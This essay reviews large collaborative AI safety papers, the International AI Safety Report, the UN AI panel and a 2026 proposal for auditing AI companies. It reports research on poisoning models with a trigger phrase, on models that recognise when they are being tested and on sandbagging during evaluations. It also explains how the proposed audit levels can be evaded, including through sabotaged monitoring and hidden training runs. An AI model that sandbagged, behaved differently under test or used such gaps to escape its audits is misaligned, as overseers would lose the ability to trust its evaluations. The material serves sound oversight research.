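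The two papers overlap. Question 210 in the language-model paper is how to verify that a developer trained a model only on the data it claims to have used, and Bucknall gave almost the same problem as an example in his talk. Anwar and colleagues put the question under data governance in the last of their 18 challenges, so a cryptographer might never find it. A newcomer interested in this problem could start with either paper, but the governance paper is probably better.

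### Where two of the questions went

*Foundational Challenges* includes a heading on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. An attacker poisons a model by planting text in its training data so that the trained model misbehaves when, say, its input contains a particular phrase. Larger models usually train on more data, so if an attacker had to control a fixed share of that data, poisoning a large model would take far more documents.

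In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment on this. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Nobody yet knows whether the same holds for the much larger models that companies sell, or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish.

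The list was meant to encourage definite results like this one. But Javier Rando, one of the experiment's lead researchers, had been a major contributor to the list, and two others on the team, Nicholas Carlini and Robert Kirk, had commented on its early outline. They would have known the question was open without reading the published list.

Progress on the question about training data has been slower. Under one proposal, the developer hands over the data and snapshots of the model from different stages of training. An inspector then repeats a stretch of the training and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. Developers may be unwilling to reveal either, and it is hard to prove that no other data was used. In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and Lennart Heim, who had both worked on the governance paper, published a study with Brundage and two others on the wider problem of how countries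 could check that they were all following agreed rules on large-scale AI development. They described six approaches, which relied on security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers. Engineers had yet to build or properly test most of the technology, and the study included its own list of research problems.

In both examples, the people who took up the question had helped write the list. Two examples are too few to establish who usually takes up such questions, but they show that follow-up research is weak evidence for the newcomer claim unless someone checks who did it. The same problem arose with the 2018 report.

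### What has dated

Anwar and colleagues expected some of the challenges to change or disappear as companies improved their models. To limit how much this would date their list, they chose fairly undisputed problems that were current or near-term and left out more speculative ones.

The section on reasoning became outdated fastest. Its open questions were whether training a model on written-out reasoning reliably improves its reasoning, and how well the improvement carries over to unfamiliar problems. In September 2024, the month the journal version appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported large gains in mathematics and programming from training smaller models on reasoning written by its R1 model. The first question now has a fairly clear answer for those subjects. The second is still worth a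 thesis, but a student who relied on the paper for the current evidence would be badly out of date.

Statements about governments have also become outdated. Anwar and colleagues saw signs that the United States might take a proactive approach to regulating AI, and cited President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. Several passages in the governance paper are also tied to that order, although the journal version came out three months after the revocation. The technical problems are still relevant, since the European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold of computing power, but a researcher who chose one of them to help American officials carry out the order lost that audience. Anwar and colleagues also called companies' "responsible scaling policies", their published plans for managing dangerous abilities, completely voluntary, but since January 2026 California has required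 the largest developers to publish such plans.

The open questions in these papers have generally stayed current longer than the summaries that accompany them. This is a problem for newcomers, who rely on the summaries and are the least able to tell when one is out of date. Yearly editions, like those of the International AI Safety Report, would help but would need funding.

### Do people read them?

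Todd Moss, who has worked on development policy at the World Bank and at think tanks, argues that organisations should write far fewer long reports. In *Death to the policy report*, he cites a 2014 World Bank analysis which found that more than 31% of the bank's policy reports had never been downloaded and almost 87% had never been cited. At the United Nations, one in five reports gets fewer than 1,000 downloads, and even a downloaded report may go unread. He says most organisations have no idea what effect their reports have. A think-tank report can easily cost more than $100,000, and he thinks the experts' time is the greater waste.

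He argues partly from his own career. Around 2003 he spent 18 months on a World Bank strategy for Africa, which he guesses ran to 120 pages and cost at least $2 million, and he doubts it changed anything. A few years later he wrote a two-page note suggesting that Nigeria buy back its foreign debt at a discount. Negotiators used it as their starting point for a deal that saved the country $18 billion, and an American official told him a long report would not have had the same effect.

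Moss has no better measure of influence than Brundage, since both rely on what people told them afterwards. His figures are also weaker evidence against long reports than they seem. Downloads are very uneven, with the top 5% of UN reports each downloaded more than 5,500 times, so a low typical figure is a poor guide to any one report. The debt note also had only a few dozen important readers, all facing the same decision. Moss accepts that a long report can be right when it presents new data or a detailed technical analysis to a specific audience.

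A list of 214 research questions isn't tied to a single decision, and nobody needs to read all of it. Anwar and colleagues tell readers to start with the introduction, look over the summary tables and then pick any challenge, because each one stands alone. Their companion website lists the questions under each challenge, with the number of the section that explains them. The European think tank interface points to a similar online repository in a summary of the governance paper. Such a paper is useful if a thousand people each read the four pages they need.

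This is a good reply to Moss, but it weakens the claim that these papers are syntheses, because a paper whose sections can be read in any order is close to an edited volume. Anwar and colleagues admit that they separated technical from social problems to make the paper easier to navigate, and that this oversimplifies how the two interact. For example, they discuss how to measure the trade-off between a model's safety and its performance in a technical section, but explain some 60 pages later, in the governance section, that this trade-off could push competing companies into taking risks that none of them wants. Someone who reads only the technical section misses one of the main reasons to study the trade-off.

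It matters less that pages go unread if the aim is to signal that a subject is important. Moss notes, without much enthusiasm, that some audiences treat a paper's size as a sign of credibility. An official may be impressed by a 100-page paper with 42 authors even if she never opens it, but a newcomer has to read it to learn anything from it.

There is little evidence that newcomers have used either paper. Anwar gave a public online talk on the 18 challenges, and the organiser's page, BuzzRobot's *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging?*, shows 38 attendees. In July 2025 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on technical AI governance. Such workshops invite papers from anyone, so newcomers could submit work, but Reuel and Bucknall were among the organisers. A thesis that starts from one of the numbered questions, or a funder's call for proposals on a particular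 box in the grid, would be better evidence, provided that neither the student nor the funder had ties to the authors.

Being listed as a source does not show that a paper has been read. *ai safety interventions*, an inventory of work in the field posted on GreaterWrong, cites both papers, but it attributes the language-model paper to "Ganguli et al." and describes it as Anthropic's framework. The paper's first page shows that none of its 42 authors is named Ganguli or lists Anthropic as an affiliation.

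## The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis commissioned by governments

A list of open problems goes out of date unless somebody pays for new editions. Since 2023, governments have backed a series of reports, the International AI Safety Report, on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI systems and ways to manage those risks. These are systems that can handle many kinds of task, such as chatbots. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on 3 February. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a briefing of the same name by the think tank BISI. The report is an evidence synthesis, meaning an assessment of what many studies, some of them in conflict, jointly show.

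### What a mandate changes

A government mandate removes several of the obstacles that Brundage describes. Once governments had held a summit on AI safety, other researchers could hardly dispute that it was a real subject. The sponsor supplied staff to run the project, a kind of work that Brundage thinks universities undervalue. Because governments had asked for the report, someone who drafted a few pages on cyberattacks could expect them to reach officials who don't read academic journals.

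The same advantages make the author list a weaker signal, since an invitation to inform thirty governments looks good on a CV. The sponsor's behaviour is more informative, because paying for staff year after year is a fairly costly way for a government to show interest in AI risks, although it is much easier politically than regulating AI companies.

The mandate also limits what the writers may say. The 2018 and 2020 reports argued for particular measures, while Bengio and his colleagues assess the evidence on measures such as testing models before release but make no specific policy recommendations. If they did, some of the thirty governments would probably soon withdraw their support.

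### From Bletchley to the second edition

The series began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there wanted a shared scientific account of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who signed both 2024 papers on open problems, has chaired the series from the start. His team published an interim report in May 2024, just before the next summit in Seoul, and the first full report in January 2025, just before the one in Paris.

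The team began issuing updates between its yearly reports because the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", as it wrote in an opinion piece quoted in *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with the chair. A "key update" in October 2025 covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and another in November covered safeguards and risk management.

Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before its release, but the report covers models from as late as November 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It came out two weeks before a summit in India. Launch events for the same text have continued since then. In September 2026, the Kenyan newspaper *The Standard* reported on one at Daystar University in Kenya.

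The second edition is narrower than the first, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. Bengio says in his foreword that the team now concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems. He thinks careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and he expects a new United Nations panel to address the broader concerns.

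### Who writes and who advises

Thirty-three people wrote the 2026 report under Bengio. The lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, led a team of three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Ben Bucknall, one of the chapter leads, had co-led the 2024 governance paper.

None of the report's 33 writers lists a leading AI company as an employer, and most work at universities and nonprofits. By contrast, OpenAI staff helped write the 2018 report. This time, eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, sent comments on the draft instead. This keeps companies from writing an assessment of their own products, but the writers have to rely on what companies choose to publish or mention in review.

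The review has two stages. Specialists read early drafts of the parts they know, and the team then sends a combined draft to three groups:

- an Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee each from 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries
- 24 senior advisers, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu
- the companies and about 30 civil-society organisations

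The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer has a veto. Some reviewers also have ties to the writers. At least five of the civil-society organisations that reviewed the report, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, employed one of the 33 writers.

Governments nominate advisers but not writers, and the advisers give only technical feedback. Australia nominated Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national research agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. China also nominated an adviser. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first full report but has none on the 2026 list. American policy had changed in the meantime. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris asked the Bletchley summit to address the full range of AI risks, while in Paris in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, said he had come to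 talk about "AI opportunity".

Bengio and colleagues state that the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The British government, as sponsor, still has influence because it owns the copyright, provides most of the administrative staff, and could stop paying for the series. An official who disliked a chapter might be able to keep its topic out of the next edition without ever editing the text. The public documents do not suggest that this has happened, and the stated reason for dropping the topics of bias and copyright is plausible.

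According to the 2026 disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any writer, adviser or supporting government, or even of its chair, Bengio, although he has "ultimate responsibility" for it. The disclaimer in the 2020 report was narrower, and its five corresponding authors stood behind the whole document.

### Who pays

The contributor list includes 14 secretariat staff, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio advises. Two people who had advised Bengio during planning became consultants to the team in July 2025. The report's account of its process does not include a budget or identify which writers received a fee.

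If the 14 staff each spent half their time on the report for a year, and a full-time post costs £70,000, coordination alone would have cost about £490,000. Both assumptions are guesses, but the result is several times the $100,000 that Moss says a think-tank report can easily exceed, and it leaves out the experts' time. Knowing the real figure would help a government or foundation considering a similar report on another part of AI policy. They could also compare it with what funders of ecology have paid for synthesis.

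### How fast will AI improve by 2030?

The speed of future AI progress is one of the most contested questions in the report, and much policy depends on it. The report starts with existing measurements, which show that AI agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The chair's press release mentions tasks of "multiple hours". Both can be true, because a system that succeeds almost every time on short tasks may succeed only half the time on much longer ones.

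The International AI Safety Report cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. If this continues, systems could handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, according to *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Companies have also announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. But the systems are "jagged", meaning they can win gold medals at mathematics and then fail to count the objects in a picture. Developers could also run short of training data or electricity.

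According to the executive summary, the path to 2030 is "uncertain", but current trends "are consistent with continued improvement". Progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

The wording is careful and the reasoning is easy to follow. The summary separates the measurement from the extrapolation and gives a cause for each possible departure from the trend. But the three paths together cover nearly everything that could happen, and the summary gives no probabilities for them. Readers also can't tell whether most experts expect the middle path or are evenly split. The team seems to have recognised the problem, since Bengio says in the foreword that this edition uses scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to be more specific.

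The missing detail matters because small differences in the trend compound quickly. If a system can do half-hour tasks at the start of 2026 and that length doubles every seven months, it will do tasks of about 58 hours, or seven working days, four years later. If the length doubles every four months, it will do tasks of about 2,000 hours, or a full working year. In July 2026 the United Nations panel gave the doubling time as "four to seven months", a range that includes both outcomes.

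The report may cite work that has not passed peer review if the writers judge it original, influential and open about its methods, limitations and opposing views. Health policy has formal systems for grading evidence, but in AI, strictly requiring peer review would exclude most of the recent evidence, because much of the important research appears first as a preprint or a company report.

### The climate panel's slower method

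Many people who want a scientific body for AI have the IPCC in mind. It was founded in 1988 and has completed six full assessments. It does not pay its authors, whose universities and institutes in effect donate their time.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau chooses among them for expertise while balancing region, sex, institution and discipline. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Drafts go through several rounds of outside review. Authors try to reach agreement by discussion, not by voting. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numbers, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%.

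Government delegates go through the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line. They can ask for changes, but the scientists can refuse any that misrepresent the research. This laborious process is a large part of why a full assessment takes five years or more, but a government that has approved a sentence about warming can't easily dispute it later in climate negotiations. No government has made a comparable commitment to anything in the International AI Safety Report, so ministers who praise it can later ignore its findings without contradicting themselves.

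| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 33 in 2026, plus the chair | Hundreds per assessment | 40 |
| Governments' part | Nominate advisers | Nominate authors, approve the summary | Appoint the members |
| Interval | About a year, with updates | Five years or more | A year, with shorter briefs |
| Who stands behind the text | No named person or government | Governments, for the summary | A "broad consensus" of members |

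### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Two of his senior advisers on the safety report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also members.

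The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, about three months after it first met. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, contributed money or help in kind. The panel's scope is much broader than the safety report's and includes farming, schools, human rights and endangered languages, but the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI.

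The speed had drawbacks. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, and its members affirm in the disclaimer their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

The two reports differ on whether chatbots damage mental health. Antena 3 reports that Bengio and his colleagues found no clear evidence in February that chatbots cause mental-health problems, though vulnerable people may use them more heavily. If so, heavy users will be in worse mental health even if chatbots do them no harm. In July the UN panel wrote in its executive summary that chatbots which flatter users and confirm their beliefs have "been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths". Later in the report the panel makes a weaker claim, that court cases allege that chatbots' failure to respond properly to suicidal users led to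 deaths.

A death can be well documented while its cause is still in dispute, and an official who reads only the summary could easily miss the distinction. New studies and lawsuits had appeared between February and July, so the panel had grounds for more concern than the safety report expressed. But the wording in the panel's summary is stronger partly because the findings were condensed. The IPCC's line-by-line approval gives dozens of hostile readers a chance to catch such sentences.

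The panel must be "policy-relevant" without prescribing policy, but it sometimes gives advice. It describes what "a balanced approach to AI governance" would contain and calls a United Nations platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, companies and scientists. That suggestion may be sensible, but it favours the panel's parent organisation. In launch remarks published by the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", though he was not bound by the panel's rule.

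The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for governments. The panel plans to publish annual reports and shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

### Synthesis is not consensus

Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2021 foundation-models report and belongs to the safety report's writing group, argues that AI policy now has a good way to synthesise evidence but not one to form scientific consensus. He uses "consensus" to mean general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence built up over time.

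One of his examples, the computing power thresholds in some AI rules, shows the difference. President Biden's executive order set one at 10²⁶ operations. Some researchers think these thresholds work if officials design them well. Others consider computing power a poor guide to risk, and a third group would use it only alongside other measures. A synthesis can report all three positions accurately without trying to resolve them. To form a consensus, the researchers would have to meet, work out why they disagree and try to settle which measure suits which purpose. If they succeeded, a legislator would learn much more from their conclusions than from the synthesis.

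Bommasani considers the safety report the best synthesis available and wants it to remain a synthesis. Producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months, so he would not also give them the job of building consensus. They could instead report agreements that experts had reached elsewhere. He would prefer experts to work on these at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He proposes a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and debates with surveys of attendees before and after the conference. He rejects the government summits as too political. An earlier *Science* article he wrote with 19 others gave governments more of a role. According to Stanford HAI's summary, it urged policymakers to create the conditions for experts to attempt a consensus.

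Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy does not belong at a scientific conference. He replies that NeurIPS already helps to form consensus whenever its reviewers decide which work is credible, that it accepts papers on policy, and that its scope has grown repeatedly since 1987. He would also limit the effort to questions that depend on technical expertise, such as which tests of a model deserve trust, and leave out whether governments should regulate AI at all. This is a fair reply, but the limit is hard to keep, because a threshold determines which companies a law covers, and many of those companies send staff to NeurIPS and help to fund it. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest can manage the problem, but the temptation is much greater when helping to decide whom the law covers than when reviewing one conference paper.

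Another objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years, and others see it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC brought them together. He adds that people who disagree about the future can still agree on better measurements or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. His example is openly released models. Experts dispute how dangerous these are, but the safety report records a high-level consensus that people should judge them by "marginal" risk, the danger they add beyond existing technology.

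That example supports his case less than he suggests. Agreement on how to frame a question is useful to researchers, but a government deciding whether to restrict open models still needs an answer. The climate comparison is also imperfect. Climate scientists were studying one physical system that changes over decades, while an AI researcher may have to revise her view because of a model released last month. His more modest proposals, such as regular surveys, seem easier to defend. Officials would learn more from a survey that showed a 90–10 split on some question than from the phrase "experts disagree".

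Bommasani wrote the paper before the UN panel existed in its present form, and he says in a later footnote that the panel's function is still unclear. The panel's task is to document scientific consensus and disagreement, and its members broadly agree with their own report. But he thinks a legitimate process must be easy for scientists to join, and the General Assembly chose all 40 members, so the panel does not really fill the gap he describes.

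Asking for consensus before acting is also dangerous, because a company that opposes a rule would only need to keep a few experts unconvinced to block it. Bengio and his colleagues describe the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A synthesis is more useful here than a consensus because its writers can report weak evidence as weak without waiting for anyone to agree.

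### Do broad panels produce cautious compromises?

Critics of the IPCC have argued for years that seeking agreement favours moderate conclusions, because experts agree most easily on expected outcomes they can quantify and so give less attention to extreme possibilities. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues made this case in *Science* in 2007, using sea level as their example. The IPCC's assessment that year projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because its experts could not agree on how to estimate it. A caveat explained the omission, but the range was easier to quote. The next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for faster ice flow and gave higher projections.

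Bommasani acknowledges this criticism and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. An AI body that had to reach consensus might therefore say least about the dangers that governments most need to understand. The International AI Safety Report has less of this problem. It can discuss the loss of human control over AI systems at length while saying that experts are divided about it, because nobody has to approve the text and being named in it does not imply agreement.

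They also include findings that their sponsors and reviewers might not like. For example, they report that models increasingly tell safety tests apart from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The British government runs an institute that carries out such tests, and most of the leading companies that reviewed the draft rely on them. The vagueness about 2030 is better evidence for the critics, but the forecasts do differ widely, and bolder writers might have been more confident than the evidence allowed.

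In the UN report, compromise more often means adding material. A box on openly released models contains praise for Mistral in Europe, Falcon in the United Arab Emirates, GigaChat and YandexGPT in Russia, and projects in India, Japan and South Korea. The panel has members from all these places. The box is accurate in what it covers, but it reads more like a list of delegations than an assessment of which models matter. Broad membership also has advantages. The report describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an example that writers drawn only from leading AI laboratories might well have missed.

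### How quickly the reports date

In February 2026 Bengio and his colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. By July the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI at more than a billion, though the two groups may have counted slightly different things. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, The Standard's September article on the Kenyan launch, still repeated the older figure.

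The figures on programming tasks went out of date even faster. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI performance on such tasks, published results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model had about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. The safety report's half-hour figure was for tasks that systems could complete "reliably", a stricter standard, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Even so, a reader who relied on the February text would have a poor idea of what the best systems could attempt three months later.

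The report's qualitative findings have lasted better than its numbers. In July the UN panel repeated that models can recognise when people are testing them, and that evidence about risks arrives more slowly than new systems do. An IPCC-style cycle would be far too slow for the numbers, and even a yearly report needs updates between editions. The two updates of late 2025 made sense because a small team can revise a few sections without asking 32 nominees and 48 organisations to review 220 pages again.

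## The 2026 paper on auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues released in January 2026, argues for one policy in detail, whereas the International AI Safety Report assesses the evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments. Under the proposed policy, independent auditors with access to confidential information would check whether leading AI companies are as safe and secure as they claim. Accountants, product testers, security specialists and AI researchers each know part of how to do this. The paper is therefore a good test of whether combining knowledge from separate fields produces something that no single field had.

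### The short version from 2020

The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Third-party auditing was the first of its ten recommendations. Brundage and colleagues noted that an AI company has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as personal data and methods that criminals could misuse, but that secrecy also helps it avoid scrutiny. An outside auditor could examine the secret material under strict conditions and tell everyone else whether the company's claims were accurate.

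The 2020 authors described four possible arrangements for auditing: by an independent body with government-backed powers, by several government agencies, by private experts, or by the companies themselves, which would publish some of the results. They didn't choose among these. They noted that nobody had yet established good techniques for auditing AI systems, doubted that a single licence could cover such a varied field, and asked who would pay. The discussion took about three pages and ended by recommending a task force to study the question.

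Seven people, including Brundage and Bengio, coauthored both papers. By 2026, they and their new coauthors had answers to most of the questions. They argue that private auditors should conduct the audits under public oversight because governments struggle to hire and keep enough technical experts. They no longer consider a company's internal audit independent enough. They still don't know who should pay for the audits.

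No single task force of the kind proposed in the 2020 report seems to have followed from it. The closest thing is the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded more than five years later, in December 2025, to agree on standards for testing AI systems. The growth of AI testing explains the forum's founding at least as well as the report does.

### How a sound test can mislead

The 2026 paper's argument depends on what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole.

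An audit can miss risks in several ways. A company usually runs many models, and the auditor may see only the safest. The company may also change a safety filter or give a model new tools after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do damage when other software strings many of its actions together. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) carelessly, so a thief could copy them and run the model without any of the safeguards.

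Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions. Since few auditors can examine everything, each auditor should also state how much they could have missed.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means the auditor has checked more directly and taken less on trust. The costs are the authors' own estimates, which they call very uncertain.

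| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still go unnoticed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | There is no evidence of a particular danger in this system | Gaps between documents and practice, other systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial view of the models' workings, internal records, staff interviews | The company's own tests hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
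| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; inspections at short notice, records that show any tampering | The company kept to its restrictions even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

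Suppose a company says its new model can't reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks giving the model attack tasks, with its safety filters on and then off. If the model fails them all, the auditor can report that she found no evidence against the claim. But she mostly has to take the company's word for how it built and tested the model, and she wouldn't learn about a more capable model that only the company's staff use.

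An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests. She looks for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs badly because it is being tested, and compares statistical signatures to confirm that customers get the same model she examined. She also interviews staff to learn whether they followed the release procedure or only filed the paperwork. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting. They would probably not expose a well-organised lie, because she assumes the areas she sampled are typical.

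For AAL-3, several auditors stay for years and compare the company's records of computing power with the training runs it has declared. Training a large model takes so much computing power that a secret run should show up as use that the declared runs don't explain. If the auditors find no unexplained use, they can say that the company isn't hiding a large successor model with better hacking skills. They still have to trust the monitoring equipment and assume that at least one of them is honest and competent.

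AAL-4 auditors assume the company will take every chance to deceive them. Separate teams make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind situations such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety, where neither side would accept the other's word.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for "frontier" AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They also recommend that the companies closest to the lead soon reach AAL-2, which the authors expected to be practical by mid-2026. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet possible, but the authors thought both might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

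### What each field supplied

The idea of stating how confident an auditor is comes from financial auditing, where accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Accountants also distinguish error from fraud, and the AALs are built around that difference. Auditors look mainly for mistakes at the two lower levels and also look for deception at the two higher ones.

The paper also uses accounting as a warning. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen was therefore checking arrangements it had helped to design, for a client whose fees it depended on. Partly for this reason, the independence rules are stricter at higher levels. At AAL-3, the audited company may not pay the auditor at all.

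Product testing shows how such a system could grow. Manufacturers put the mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, on 22 billion products a year. Some do so because regulators require testing, and others because customers and retailers prefer products with a trusted mark. Outside bodies also check that the laboratories are competent. This experience offers many lessons about why companies might agree to audits and who could supervise the auditors, but it had less influence on the levels.

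Security specialists contributed a method from penetration testing, in which companies hire testers to break into their systems. The testers look for unexpected combinations of small weaknesses instead of working through a checklist. They also know that a failed break-in proves little about what a better-funded attacker could do. An AAL-1 auditor has the same problem when a model fails her tests, because someone more skilled might have got it to perform better.

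The focus on whole companies owes much to aviation and other industries where an accident can kill many people. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and 39% of the employees meant to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management. Testing the parts wouldn't have revealed that pressure, which is a good argument for the staff interviews at AAL-2.

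AI evaluators know what each kind of access reveals about a model, and how a model or its developer can spoil a test. Brundage and colleagues found no established definition of "very high assurance" among auditors, so for AAL-4 they drew on arms-control inspections.

The check on hidden training runs is the clearest example of combining fields to produce something new. Accountants routinely look for items missing from a company's books. AI researchers know that a large training run uses a lot of computing power, and specialists in hardware and cryptography know how to make records of that use hard to forge. An auditor needs all three kinds of expertise to conclude that a company has no secret large model, and none of these fields would have had much reason to design such an audit alone.

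This supports Brundage's claim about silos, although the new part has so far only been proposed. Auditors can already work at AAL-1, but that level is mostly existing AI evaluation with a clearer account of its limits. That account is still useful, because without it a company can call a three-week test an "audit" and let customers assume it was more thorough.

### Could a small team have written it?

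Smaller groups had already covered some of the paper's material. In 2020 Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and seven colleagues drew lessons for AI from auditing in other industries, and the 2026 paper cites later proposals that model AI audits on financial ones. Its appendix on other industries relies mainly on published histories, standards and accident investigations, so one or two diligent people could have compiled it.

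None of the 48 authors lists an accounting firm, an aviation body or a food-safety body as an employer, even though Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing offers "perhaps the richest set of analogies". Some may have worked in those fields, since four describe themselves as independent and the title page doesn't list past careers. Even so, the authors seem to have learned much of what they say about other industries by reading.

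The group was still broad, with members from 26 institutions (counting Oxford once and leaving out "Independent"), including law schools, nonprofits, an insurance company and UL Solutions, a product-testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. It comfortably exceeds Brundage's rough thresholds for authors, institutions and sectors.

The appendix on how people test AI systems today best shows the value of having many authors. Much of this practice is confidential, and where no published source existed, the authors relied on their own experience. They report software faults that appear only after hours of testing, companies that switch to a weaker version of a model when their servers are busy, and mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results. Six authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, nonprofits that test AI models, and would have encountered such problems themselves.

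Three people could have interviewed those six, but they might have learned less, because testers usually work under confidential contracts and have more reason to be frank in a paper they can edit. A team of perhaps five, including an evaluator, a security specialist and a former auditor, could probably have designed the four levels. The larger group helped most by supplying details and checking that the proposal made sense to insurers and lawyers as well as to AI researchers.

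The paper had 48 authors, but they had finished most of it before they learned that someone had already used the term "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning.

The parts of the 2026 paper are more connected than those of the 2024 lists of open problems. The access auditors need, the independence rules they must follow and the price of their work all depend on the level of the audit. A reader who skipped the section on levels would have trouble following the rest, which is a good sign that the paper is a synthesis rather than an edited volume.

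### What is known about how it was made

Little public information exists about how the paper was written. Brundage was still working on it when he wrote his essay on megapapers. The paper's survey of current AI testing describes the situation in December 2025, and the authors were still consulting sources on 10 and 11 January, a few days before the launch on 15 January.

In the acknowledgements, they thank 13 people by name for feedback, including the economist Tyler Cowen and Shahar Avin, who led the 2018 malicious-use report with Brundage. They also thank two people for general support and two for formatting and copy-editing. They don't mention a workshop, a starting date or a funder. The 2020 authors were more open about this and included an appendix on their workshop and writing process.

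Only Brundage, the corresponding author, vouches for the whole text. The title page doesn't show which of the others did most of the writing, whereas the asterisks in the credentials paper partly did, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a broad collaboration or the work of a few people with many reviewers.

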